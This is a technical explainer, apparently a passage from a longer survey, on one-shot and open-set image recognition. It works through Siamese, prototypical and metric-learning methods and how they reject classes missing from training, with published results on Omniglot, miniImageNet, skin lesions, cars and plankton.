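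p = σ(b + Σ αⱼ |uⱼ − vⱼ|), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u and v are the two embeddings. The model takes the absolute difference between each pair of corresponding numbers and multiplies it by a learned weight αⱼ. The function σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. The published formula has no constant b, but without one, two identical drawings would always score exactly 0.5. Because both copies of the network share their weights, swapping the two drawings doesn't change the score.

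The real embeddings have 4,096 numbers. Suppose instead that they have three, that b is 3, and that the weights are −4, −1 and 0. A query has the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5).

| Stored drawing | Embedding | Differences from the query | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same character | (0.8, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Different character | (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.43 |

Koch and colleagues trained the network on verification, which means deciding whether two drawings show the same character. The loss is −ln p for a matching pair and −ln(1 − p) for a non-matching pair, so the two pairs above have losses of 0.09 and 0.55. Training on these pairs therefore mostly lowers the score of the different character.

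Training on pairs also turns a small dataset into a large one. *One Shot Learning and Siamese Networks in Keras*, a programmer's tutorial on rebuilding the network, calculates that the 19,280 drawings of the 964 training characters form about 186 million pairs. Only 183,160 of those pairs show the same character twice. A network trained on random pairs could be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "different", so developers balance matching and non-matching pairs. Koch and colleagues used sets of 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 sampled pairs, with equal numbers from each of the 30 training alphabets. They also made eight slightly rotated, stretched or shifted copies of each pair, which brought the largest set to 1.35 million pairs.

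### A 20-way trial

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. In a 20-way one-shot trial, it gets a gallery of 20 drawings, one for each of 20 characters from an alphabet it has never seen. The query is another person's drawing of one of those characters. The network pairs the query with each stored drawing and scores each pair. Suppose the right character scores 0.92, a lookalike scores 0.43, and the other 18 score below 0.2. The system gives the query the name of the highest-scoring drawing, which is correct here. One-shot accuracy is the share of such trials the system gets right, and random guessing would get 5%.

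| Method | 20-way one-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Features of an ordinary 964-character classifier | 86.5% |
| Siamese network | 92.0% |
| HBPL | 95.2% |
| People | 95.5% |
| BPL | 96.7% |

Picking the stored drawing whose pixels are most similar to the new one gets only about a quarter of trials right. HBPL and its successor BPL (Bayesian Program Learning), both by Lake and colleagues, model a character as a sequence of pen strokes. They learn about strokes from recordings of people drawing, which the two neural networks did not use.

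In *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report on their own benchmark, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) note that people could probably do better than 95.5%, since they answered quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy. The Siamese network made nearly twice as many errors as people. Its lead over the ordinary classifier is a little hard to interpret, because Koch and colleagues trained it with the distorted copies as well as pairs, and either could have helped.

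### Contrastive and triplet losses

Koch's network learns how to weigh the differences between two embeddings. Many other systems instead train the embeddings so that the plain distance between them is meaningful. In 2005 Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, proposed this for cases where the categories are numerous and "not known during training". The contrastive loss, in the form that later became usual, scores a pair at distance d as follows:

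- same class: d²
- different classes: max(0, m − d)²

The margin m is the distance beyond which a pair of drawings from different classes adds nothing to the loss. Suppose m is 1 and a drawing of character A lies at (0, 0). Another drawing of A at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.5 away, so this pair adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. A drawing of B at (0.6, 0) is 0.6 away, so its pair with the first drawing adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A drawing of C at (1.2, 0.5) is 1.3 away, which is beyond the margin, so its pair adds nothing.

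The triplet loss compares distances instead of judging each pair alone. It takes a drawing (the anchor), another drawing of the same class (the positive) and a drawing of a different class (the negative):

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + α)

With α = 0.2, the triplet of the two As and B has a loss of 0.25 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.09. Replacing B with C gives 0.25 − 1.69 + 0.2, which is below zero, so the loss is 0. Many triplets have zero loss and contribute nothing to training, so *MassFace* (2019), a face recognition system, searches each batch for those that still have a positive loss.

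The two losses treat variation within a class differently. *FaceNet* (2015), another face recognition system, uses triplets on the grounds that pair training pushes all faces of one person onto a single point, whereas triplet training only requires a gap between that person's faces and other people's.

That freedom can make it harder to set a threshold. Suppose people draw one character in very different ways, so two drawings of it are at a squared distance of 1.0, and the nearest other character is at 1.3. For a simpler character, these squared distances are 0.2 and 0.5. Both triplets have zero loss, and the nearest stored drawing is correct in each case. But a threshold loose enough to accept the correct match at 1.0 would also accept the wrong character at 0.5. The contrastive loss would penalise both the matching pair at 1.0 and the non-matching pair at 0.5, because it applies the same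 margin to every class.

### Episodes and class averages

Training on pairs differs slightly from the test, where the network has to choose among many candidates at once. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) therefore trained on episodes that imitate the test on a small scale. For each episode, they picked a few training classes, then took one or more examples of each as a temporary gallery and other examples of the same classes as queries. The network gives each query a probability for every class in the gallery, and training raises the probability of the right one. The next episode uses other classes, so the network can't do well by memorising a fixed list.

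A matching network computes these probabilities by applying softmax to the similarity scores between the query and the stored examples. For the daisy photograph in the earlier example, this gives the daisy 60%, the poppy 31% and the thistle 9%. If a class has several stored examples, its probability is the sum of theirs.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) simplified this in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. They average the embeddings of each class's stored examples into a single point, the prototype, and apply softmax to the negative squared distances from the query to the prototypes. For example, if three drawings of one character have embeddings at (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1), their prototype is at (2, 1). If another character's prototype is at (4, 2), a query at (2, 2) is at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the two prototypes. The probability of the first character is then e^(−1)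 / (e^(−1) + e^(−4)), or about 95%. The cattle system also averages embeddings to enrol animals.

With one stored example per class, the prototype is that example, and the two methods differ only in how they measure distance. Snell and colleagues used squared Euclidean distance instead of the cosine. They also found that training on harder episodes than those in the test helps, so they trained with 60 characters at a time. The table shows 20-way accuracy on characters not in the training set.

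| Method | One stored drawing | Five stored drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| Features of an ordinary classifier | 69.5% | 89.1% |
| Siamese network, rebuilt by Vinyals and colleagues | 88.0% | 96.5% |
| Matching network | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| Prototypical network | 96.0% | 98.9% |

These figures are not comparable with the human score of 95.5%. People had to tell apart 20 characters from the same alphabet, while Vinyals and colleagues chose their 20 without regard to alphabet. They also used more characters for training, and quadrupled the number by counting each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as new characters.

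### When a learned comparison carries over to new classes

Koch and colleagues argued that if a network's features can tell whether two drawings match in one set of alphabets, they ought to work for other alphabets too, provided the training alphabets were varied. In their abstract, reprinted on the web page *Siamese Networks for One Shot Recognition*, they extend the claim to "entirely new classes from unknown distributions".

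For this to work, the new classes must differ from one another in features the network learned to use in training. In the three-number example above, the third number has a weight of 0, as it might if it never helped to separate the training characters. Suppose a new character has a stored embedding of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), which differs from the query's only in the third number. The network has learned to ignore that number, so the new character scores σ(3) = 0.95 and beats the right character, which scored 0.92.

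Models perform much worse when the training alphabets are less varied. Lake and colleagues released versions of the training set with only five alphabets, which they consider closer to the experience of a person learning to write. For their 2019 report, they also retrained prototypical networks for the original test, in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet.

| Method | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
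|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| Features of an ordinary classifier | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| BPL | 96.7% | 95.8% |

The prototypical network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.3% on the original test, and its error rate then more than doubled with five alphabets. BPL's accuracy hardly fell because its designers built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, so it had less to learn from the data. The same assumption makes it useless for photographs of flowers or faces.

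Lake and colleagues stress that characters from different alphabets are easier to tell apart, but their own results suggest that the extra training characters mattered more, at least for this network. When they added the rotated characters but kept the harder test, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 94.0%, most of the way back to 96.0%. They also used more characters per episode in that run, so the rotations may not account for the whole gain. The gap between the two tests was larger for another model, the variational homoencoder, which scored 81.3% on the original test and 95.2% on the easier one.

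Later networks did better on the original test. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes a network that compares two drawings part by part before reducing them to a score, so it can match a stroke in one with the same stroke in the other. Its accuracy was 97.5% with 30 training alphabets and no added rotations, better than people or BPL. With five alphabets, accuracy fell to 79.0%, but adding rotated characters raised it to 95.1%. Rotations can therefore supply some of the variety that more alphabets would provide. The network has to run once for every stored drawing, whereas a gallery of embeddings needs only a quick calculation for each.

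The clearest failure is on photographs of dogs. Vinyals and colleagues trained a matching network on ImageNet without 118 randomly chosen classes, then tested it on those classes in 5-way one-shot trials, where guessing gets 20%. It scored 93.2%. When they instead removed all 118 dog classes and tested on dogs, accuracy fell to 58.8%. Features from an ordinary classifier did about as badly, at 59.8%. A network trained on every class, including dogs, got about 99%, so the photographs contained enough information to tell the breeds apart.

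Vinyals and colleagues suspect that their training episodes were too easy, since they mixed random classes and rarely required separating similar ones. That may be part of the explanation, but the ordinary classifier had the same trouble without training on episodes. A simpler explanation is that a network never trained to tell terriers from spaniels lacks the features for doing so. This weakness would show up with a gallery of new dog breeds but not with one of assorted new objects.

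Networks trained on Omniglot also lose accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without retraining, and with only ten candidates, the Siamese network was right 70% of the time and the matching network 72%. The digits are new classes, and they were also written by different people with different tools, which adds to the difficulty. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) reports that text-recognition models, which read passages instead of matching single characters, still struggle beyond a handful of scripts.

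### The right character is always in the gallery

One-shot naming also requires the correct class to be among the candidates. On Omniglot it always is, because each query shows a character that has an example in the gallery. Vinyals and colleagues define the task as assigning each query to one of N given classes, which makes it a closed-set test.

Two systems can have the same one-shot accuracy but differ greatly in how well they would reject a character that is missing from the gallery.

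| System and trial | Score of the right drawing | Best score among the wrong drawings |
|---|---|---|
| System A, trial 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| System A, trial 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| System B, trial 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| System B, trial 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both systems choose the right drawing in both trials, so their one-shot accuracy is 100%. If we remove the right drawing from each gallery, the query becomes an input from an unknown class, and its best match is the highest-scoring wrong drawing. For System A, any threshold between 0.20 and 0.85 accepts both known queries and rejects both unknown ones, so its AUROC is 1. No threshold does this for System B, because one unknown query scores 0.80 and one known query scores only 0.30. Its AUROC is 3/4.

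Training on episodes can make this worse, because softmax uses only the differences between distances, just as it does with raw scores. In the prototype example above, a query at (−8, 22) is at squared distances of 541 and 544 from the two prototypes, yet the first character gets a probability of 95%, the same as for the query at (2, 2). A system would therefore have to use distance rather than probability to reject this query.

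The Siamese network scores each pair separately, so all 20 scores can be low at once. This is an advantage in an open-set test, where the new drawing may match none of the stored ones. The Keras tutorial calls it a flaw because the network doesn't use the fact that exactly one stored drawing is right, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to do well on Omniglot.

Verification accuracy involves a threshold, but only for one pair at a time. If a network wrongly accepts 1% of pairs that don't match, and its errors are independent, then a query from an unknown class has an 18% chance of matching at least one of 20 stored drawings.

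Some of the best Omniglot results rely on an even stronger assumption, that each query shows a different character. Polis and Ilin's network reached 100% when it received 20 queries together under this assumption. An algorithm found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score, so a query that was hard to place could be named by elimination. The human score of 95.5% comes from a different task, in which people had to identify one query at a time. A plant app can't use elimination, because two users may photograph the same species and a third may photograph one that is not on the list.

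Omniglot is now too easy to separate good methods from better ones. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built *OmniPrint*, a generator of printed characters, to replace it because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot and its mouse-drawn characters did not look natural. OmniPrint is harder, but it keeps the N-way format, so every query still has its class in the gallery. Either dataset could serve as an open-set test if some trials left the correct character out of the gallery.

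## Training few-shot models to answer "none of these"

In the Omniglot trials, the right character was always among the stored drawings, so the networks were not trained to reject a query. In few-shot open-set recognition, the system has only a few stored examples of each known class and must reject queries from all other classes. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, trained a network for this task on trials in which some queries had no match, using one or five stored examples of each known class.

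### Episodes in which some queries have no match

Liu and colleagues started from the prototypical network, which assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average embedding. They used miniImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 photographs each, and split it into 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing.

Each training episode uses ten randomly chosen training classes. Five have stored examples and five have none, but the queries come from all ten. A beetle class might be known in one episode and unknown in the next, so the network can't succeed by memorising which classes to reject. Training ran for 30,000 episodes.

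The 600 test episodes have the same form and draw their classes from the 20 test classes. The network was not trained on any of these classes, so the known classes in a test episode differ from the unknown ones only in having stored examples.

For a query from a known class, the loss is the usual one, −ln p, where p is the probability of the right class. For a query from an unknown class, no name in the gallery is right, and the loss is

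loss = Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For a training query that belongs to none of the known classes, the loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities with its sign reversed. With five known classes, the loss is −0.46 if the query gets a probability of 0.9 for one class and 0.025 for each of the others. If it gets 0.2 for every class, the loss is −1.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore moves the probabilities for these queries towards an even spread. In use, the system rejects a query if its highest probability is below a threshold.

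As in any prototypical network, these probabilities depend only on the differences between distances, so the system can still accept a query that is far from every class average.

### A separate scale for each class

The prototypical network measures distance in the same way in every direction and for every class. That is good enough for finding the nearest class, but rejection also requires an outer limit around each class, and the best limit may be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Liu and colleagues therefore use

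d(x, class k) = Σ aₖⱼ (xⱼ − μₖⱼ)²

Here μₖ is the class average, and aₖⱼ is the weight given to differences in the j-th number of the embedding. These weights would normally come from the variation within the class, but a single photograph isn't enough to measure it. So a second trained network predicts the weights from each stored example, and the system averages them over the class.

For example, suppose a class has its average at (2, 1) and weights of 4 and 0.25. A query at (3, 1) has a plain squared distance of 1 and a scaled distance of 4. For a query at (2, 3), these distances are 4 and 1. With a limit of 2, the model would accept only the first query under the plain distance and only the second under the scaled one.

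The table shows the results with five known classes. The first row is the prototypical network with a threshold.

| Version | Accuracy, one example | AUROC, one example | Accuracy, five examples | AUROC, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 56.3% | 0.589 | 74.2% | 0.660 |
| With the even-spread loss | 56.3% | 0.609 | 74.1% | 0.679 |
| With the scaled distance | 57.9% | 0.587 | 75.3% | 0.665 |
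| With both | 58.3% | 0.617 | 75.1% | 0.699 |

The full method raises AUROC by about 3 points with one example and 4 with five. The scaled distance alone had no measurable effect on rejection, given margins of error of about 0.6 points. The best one-example version still ranks an unknown query above a known one in 38% of pairs.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing these figures. Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*, ran the official code and got an AUROC of 0.594 with one example and 0.642 with five. With a different, pretrained network, the method reached 0.649 and 0.736, against 0.525 and 0.591 for a prototypical network with a threshold. The method therefore seems to beat that baseline, but the baseline is weak.

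### Image backgrounds as unknown classes

During training, inputs from classes without stored examples can stand in for unknown classes. Another source of stand-ins is the background of a photograph, which Song, Zhang and Lin (2022) used in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, for example, the lawn belongs to none of the known classes.

The method finds the background by computing a heat map, scaled from 0 to 1, of the places in the image that count as evidence for its class. It multiplies the network's features at each place by one minus the heat map value, so a place with a value of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its signal. One pass usually finds only the most distinctive part, such as a dog's head, so the method repeats the process on what is left. Four passes worked best with one stored example. The method then adds one or more "background"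 classes to the known ones and trains the class weights on both the stored examples and their backgrounds.

In tests on tieredImageNet, a set of 608 classes, with five stored examples, the pretrained network alone had an AUROC of 0.785. Training in episodes with cosine similarity raised it to 0.810, and adding backgrounds raised it to 0.824. Improving the heat maps and also retraining the known classes' weights brought it to 0.828. Backgrounds contributed about a third of the total gain.

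They also compared AUROC on miniImageNet and on bird species.

| Method | miniImageNet, one example | miniImageNet, five examples | Birds, one example | Birds, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 0.518 | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.646 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.606 | 0.674 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Episodes with cosine similarity | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.751 |
| Backgrounds added | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.837 |

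The cosine baseline beats Liu and colleagues' method by 9 to 10 points in every column, far more than that method gained from its special loss and distance. Backgrounds add 1 to 2 points on miniImageNet and 8 to 9 on birds.

The large gain on birds is odd if stand-ins work by resembling real unknown classes, because an unknown bird looks like a bird, not a branch or the sky. Perhaps the backgrounds teach the classifier to ignore a bird's surroundings, which would also explain why accuracy on known birds rose by about 5 points.

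The background classes must be fitted to each gallery. When Song and colleagues used one shared set for all episodes, accuracy with five examples fell from about 84% to 75%. Enrolling a new class therefore takes a short round of training, not just adding a vector as in a plain gallery.

### Rotated images as unknown classes

In *Open-Set Recognition via Augmentation-Based Similarity Learning*, Esmaeilpour, Shu and Liu (2022) rotate training images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees to stand in for unknown classes. They label a rotated image as a different class even though it shows the same kind of object. Their tests are not few-shot, since each known class has many training images.

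One method first trains an ordinary classifier on the known classes. It then adds a second loss that compares images in pairs and also uses spare outputs for unknown classes. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their probability lists. Suppose there are two known classes and one spare output, and two duck photographs get (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their similarity is 0.73, which should be near 1. An upside-down duck at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.10 with the first duck, which should be near 0. After training, an image's score for "unknown" is its total probability on the spare outputs.

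The method's AUROC averaged 0.880 over five small benchmarks, against 0.870 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It gained 4 points on two benchmarks where the known classes are vehicles and the unknown ones are animals. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet it scored 0.831 and 0.756, below the 0.936 and 0.830 that Vaze and colleagues had already reached using the maximum logit of a well-trained ordinary classifier. Rotations help a modestly trained network, but these results don't show that they would help a better one.

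### When stand-ins do not resemble the real unknowns

All three methods assume that a network trained to reject its stand-ins will also reject real unknown classes. This works less well for rotation on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed in the street, where Esmaeilpour and colleagues scored 0.890 against 0.942 for the best earlier method. They suspect the cause is digits such as 0 and 8, which look the same upside down, so the network is trained to treat two nearly identical images as different classes.

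Stand-ins can also be too easy to detect. When Esmaeilpour and colleagues rotated images by 30 to 60 degrees instead of by quarter turns, the average AUROC fell from 0.880 to 0.834. They think such rotations leave visible traces, which the network can detect without learning anything about objects. Blur, noise and colour changes also worked less well than quarter turns.

Nag and colleagues object to training a model to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an unknown one. If the known classes are dog, bird and truck, a cat should look more like a dog than a truck, so a target of one third for each is wrong. They also tested classes from another source. After training on German traffic signs, Liu and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.910 on other German signs but only 0.733 on Chinese ones, with five stored examples. Part of that drop comes from the method doing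 worse on Chinese signs in general, since its accuracy on the known signs also fell, from 94% to 79%.

Stand-ins that closely resemble known classes cause a different problem. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers with real photographs of extra classes as stand-ins. On small benchmarks, this raised the open-set classification rate by up to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, two methods that shorten the embeddings of stand-ins helped less as the stand-ins became more like the known classes, and eventually made results worse.

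Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when it sees a stand-in for an unknown class. The classifier can do this by shortening the image's embedding, which moves all its raw scores towards zero. If a stand-in resembles a known class, training shortens that class's embeddings too. In a test with handwritten digits and stand-ins that looked like 1 or 9, the share of 1s that methods training for an even spread accepted and named correctly fell as low as 58%, while the share stayed above 96% for most other digits. Giving the stand-ins their own output avoided this drop, because the network then needs long embeddings to recognise them.

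### Trained rejection against a plain threshold

On strong pretrained networks, training for rejection can still beat a threshold, but usually by a few points and only with some methods. The most direct few-shot evidence comes from video. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, compared four approaches on a network pretrained on 400 kinds of human action:

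- a threshold on the highest similarity score
- an even-spread loss, much like that of Liu and colleagues
- an extra "unknown" class with a learned embedding
- a discriminator, a small network that takes the difference between the query and its nearest known class and judges whether they match

The table gives AUROC with five known classes and five stored examples of each.

| Dataset | Threshold | Even spread | Extra class | Discriminator |
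|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 (dives) | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| SSv2 (handling objects) | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.776 | 0.816 |
| NTURGBD (two people interacting) | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| HMDB51 (general actions) | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| UCF101 (general actions) | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.819 | 0.989 |

On average, the even-spread loss scores 1 point higher than the threshold, the discriminator 4 points higher and the extra class 4 points lower. The discriminator is Berti and colleagues' own method, and it also improved accuracy on known classes, so some of its advantage may come from better embeddings. The extra class did badly here but worked best for van den Bergh and colleagues, probably because their known classes were fixed. In few-shot episodes the known classes keep changing, so one learned "unknown" has to suit every gallery, as with the shared backgrounds.

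Even the threshold method in this comparison used a network trained in episodes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested networks without further training, though with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and many examples of each. They scored images by their distance to nearby training images in the embeddings of DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. On four test sets this did about as well as NegPrompt, a method trained for rejection. On two harder sets it did far better, accepting only 8.9% of unknown images when it accepted 95% of known ones. Ordinary further training on the ImageNet classes made DINOv2 worse on three of the four sets. Training separate parts of the network on separate groups of classes gave better results than DINOv2 without further training.

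Some thresholds are still unsafe with strong embeddings. On aircraft models, Chen and colleagues found that replacing an older network with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that a softmax threshold accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But the threshold also accepted more of the unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, up from 48% to 87%. Their own evidence test, which uses no stand-ins for unknown classes, cut that share to 7% but rejected 70% of the known aircraft.

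## Skin lesions of a type missing from training

A phone app that names skin lesions will receive photographs of many conditions outside its list. HAM10000, a widely used skin image dataset, has seven classes, while researchers at Google counted 419 types of skin condition. Battle, Atapour-Abarghouei and McGough (2022), in *Siamese Neural Networks for Skin Cancer Classification and New Class Detection*, looked for a network that could name lesions and flag new types. They trained it only on known lesions, with no stand-ins for unknown classes.

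They used three sets of images. PAD-UFES-20 has 2,298 clinical photographs, the closest of the three to what a phone user would take. HAM10000 has 10,015 images that doctors took through a skin magnifier, and ISIC2019 has 25,998 images of that kind, including those in HAM10000. They withheld one harmless lesion type from each set as the new class. In the clinical photographs this was seborrhoeic keratosis, a common warty growth, and in the other two sets it was vascular lesions. They used 530 photographs of faces as an easier test.

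The network, trained with the triplet loss, turns each image into an embedding of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. When every test image showed a known lesion type, the best networks correctly classified 74% of the clinical photographs, 85% of the HAM10000 images and 78% of the ISIC2019 images.

### A distance rule and a probability rule

The gallery contains the embeddings of all the training images. The distance rule assigns the query the most common class among the stored embeddings within a fixed radius of it. If there are none, it labels the query "new". For the clinical photographs the radius was 0.7, which for embeddings of length 1 corresponds to a similarity score of about 0.76.

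The probability rule takes the 26 nearest stored embeddings, however far away they are, and gives each class a probability equal to its share of them. With a threshold of 0.7, a query with 19 moles among its 26 neighbours (73%) counts as a mole, and one with 18 (69%) counts as new. If a face lies far from every lesion but its 26 nearest neighbours are all moles, this rule calls it a mole with 100% probability. The distance rule would reject this face, but the probability rule can only reject queries that lie between classes.

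The table shows the share of images that each rule rejected as new. The last column averages the rejection rates of the known lesion types. Where a cell in that column has two figures, the first is from the test with faces.

| Images | Rule | Faces | Withheld lesion | Known lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | distance | 62.45% | 15.32% | 4.92% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | probability | 16.42% | 5.53% | 4.01%, 3.32% |
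| HAM10000 | distance | 23.21% | 8.45% | 7.07% |
| HAM10000 | probability | 10.00% | 8.45% | 10.94% |
| ISIC2019 | distance | 2.08% | 11.86% | 5.61% |
| ISIC2019 | probability | 5.28% | 7.11% | 5.39%, 4.01% |

On the clinical photographs, the distance rule flagged 331 of the 530 faces as unknown, and the system diagnosed the other 199 as lesions. The rule flagged only 15% of the images of the withheld lesion type. The system diagnosed the other 85% as one of the five known types, three of which are cancers.

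The distance rule did better than the probability rule on the withheld lesion in two of the three sets. On HAM10000 both rules caught 8.45% of the withheld lesion's images, but the probability rule also rejected 10.94% of the known lesions, so it rejected known lesions more often than new ones, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

### Small and large galleries

The distance rule caught the largest shares of both faces and withheld lesions on the smallest set, although the networks were more accurate on the larger sets. On the smallest set, the probability rule also caught its largest share of faces, but its smallest share of withheld lesions. Battle and colleagues suggest that the larger sets filled the embedding space with more stored examples. The distance rule rejects a query only if no stored embedding lies within the radius, so adding an example can enlarge the region it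 accepts but never shrink it. Suppose each stored embedding independently has a 0.05% chance of lying within the radius of a given face. The rule would then reject about 41% of faces with 1,800 stored embeddings and almost none with 20,000.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since the sets also differ in the kind of photograph, the type of lesion withheld and the network used. It also can't explain why the distance rule detected 12% of the vascular lesions on ISIC2019 but only 2% of the faces, because the rule used the same gallery for both. A better test would remove stored examples while keeping the network fixed, which Battle and colleagues leave to later work.

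### How a new class lands on a known one

The low detection rates for withheld lesions follow from what the triplet loss rewards. Suppose moles have a darkness of about 0.9 and carcinomas 0.3, while roughness varies from 0 to 1 in both. Two moles have roughness 0.1 and 0.9, and a carcinoma has roughness 0.1. If the embedding records both features, the two moles are 0.8 apart and the first mole is 0.6 from the carcinoma. With squared distances and a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.64 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.48. If the network ignores roughness, the two moles coincide and the loss falls to 0.

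Training therefore favours a network that discards roughness, because roughness varies within each training class and doesn't separate one class from another. A new lesion type then appears with darkness 0.88 and roughness 2. It would be at least 1.0 from any mole if the network kept both features, but with darkness alone it is about 0.02 away, inside the group of moles, so a threshold loose enough to accept moles will accept it too.

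Milbich, Roth and colleagues (2020) describe this process in *Sharing Matters for Generalization in Deep Metric Learning* and test it on photographs of 196 car models, half of which they used to train a network. An image's nearest neighbour showed the same model 90.7% of the time for the training models and 79.9% for the new ones. Part of this gap may come from testing on new photographs rather than new models. However, when they replaced the trained weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, the figure for new models rose to 81.4%, so training had made that layer worse than a random one at separating new models.

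Their remedy adds a second embedding, trained on triplets in which all three images come from different classes, so that the network has to learn features that occur across classes, such as colour or viewing angle. The two embeddings together reached 87.0% on new models, compared with 81.5% for an ordinary embedding of the same size.

*A Framework to Enhance Generalization of Deep Metric Learning methods* (2021) found that a network trained on bird species focused on the head and gave less attention to other regions that might identify unseen species. *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) proves that with modest errors in the training labels, the triplet loss also pulls each class towards a single point, although in principle it lets a class stay spread out, as *FaceNet* argued.

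Scaling embeddings to length 1 may make the problem worse. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, images of new classes tend to get short embeddings, and scaling removes this difference in length. For example, an embedding of (0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.95, 0.32), whose similarity to a known class at (1, 0) is 0.95.

### Measuring the crowding

Xuan, Souvenir and Pless (2018), in *Deep Randomized Ensembles for Metric Learning*, trained a network with 96-dimensional embeddings on 96 car models, then gave it photographs of 98 other models. For each new photograph, they found the highest similarity score with any training image. Most of these scores were above 0.9, although two random directions in 96 dimensions usually have a similarity between −0.2 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have accepted most of the unseen cars as known models. The paper does not report scores for new photographs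 of the training models in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how well a higher threshold would work.

They then put the 96 models into 24 random groups of four and trained a network to treat each group as a single class, so a Porsche and an Audi might share a class. This alone moved new cars somewhat farther from the training images. Training several networks on different random groupings and joining their embeddings moved new cars much farther, and 24 networks moved them farther than four did.

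Joining embeddings helps because a car of a new model that is close to a known model in one embedding is unlikely to be close to that same model in all of them. If each embedding has length 1, the similarity score of the joined embeddings is the average of the separate scores. A new car might score 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 against a Porsche in four embeddings, for an average of 0.35. Another photograph of the same Porsche model would score high in all four.

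With 48 networks, the nearest neighbour of a new car's image showed the same car model 86.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best earlier method. But the gain requires training and running all 48 networks, which would be a burden on a phone. Xuan and colleagues also did not test rejection.

### Tight groups can also help

Packing each known class tightly leaves more empty space between classes, so new classes that land there are easier to reject. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with two embeddings each, one tightly grouped and one more spread out. They tested the networks on eight other datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. In one network, the tight embedding accepted 65% of unknown images, compared with 88% for the spread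 one.

Tight groups helped with rejecting new classes but made it harder to train a classifier to name them from examples. The classifier got 66% of images wrong with the tight embedding and 42% with the spread one.

In *OLÉ*, Lezama, Qiu and colleagues (2017) trained a face classifier on 500 people, with and without an added loss that puts the embeddings of different people at right angles. Given photographs of 30 other people, the classifier trained without the loss typically assigned one of the 500 names with a probability close to 1. With the loss, the highest probability for most photographs was near 1/500. Both versions started from a network already trained on faces, which probably supplied features for telling new people apart.

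### Near and far unknown classes

A near unknown class resembles the known ones, like a new lesion type in a skin classifier or a lookalike statue in a museum recognition system. A far unknown class has little in common with them, like a photograph of a house number given to a plankton classifier. The house number differs from plankton in almost every feature, including those the network represents, whereas an unlisted plankton species may differ only in features that training discarded. A test on far classes can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

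In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from Daya Bay, China. They trained on 54 classes and tested on 26 other biological classes, 12 classes of bubbles, fragments and particles, and seven unrelated datasets. The table shows the share of unknown images that each method accepted as known when it accepted 95% of the known images.

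| Score | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.6% | 21.4% | 0% |
| ViM | 23.1% | 13.8% | 0.01% |
| Energy | 23.6% | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 35.3% | 37.3% | 47.4% |

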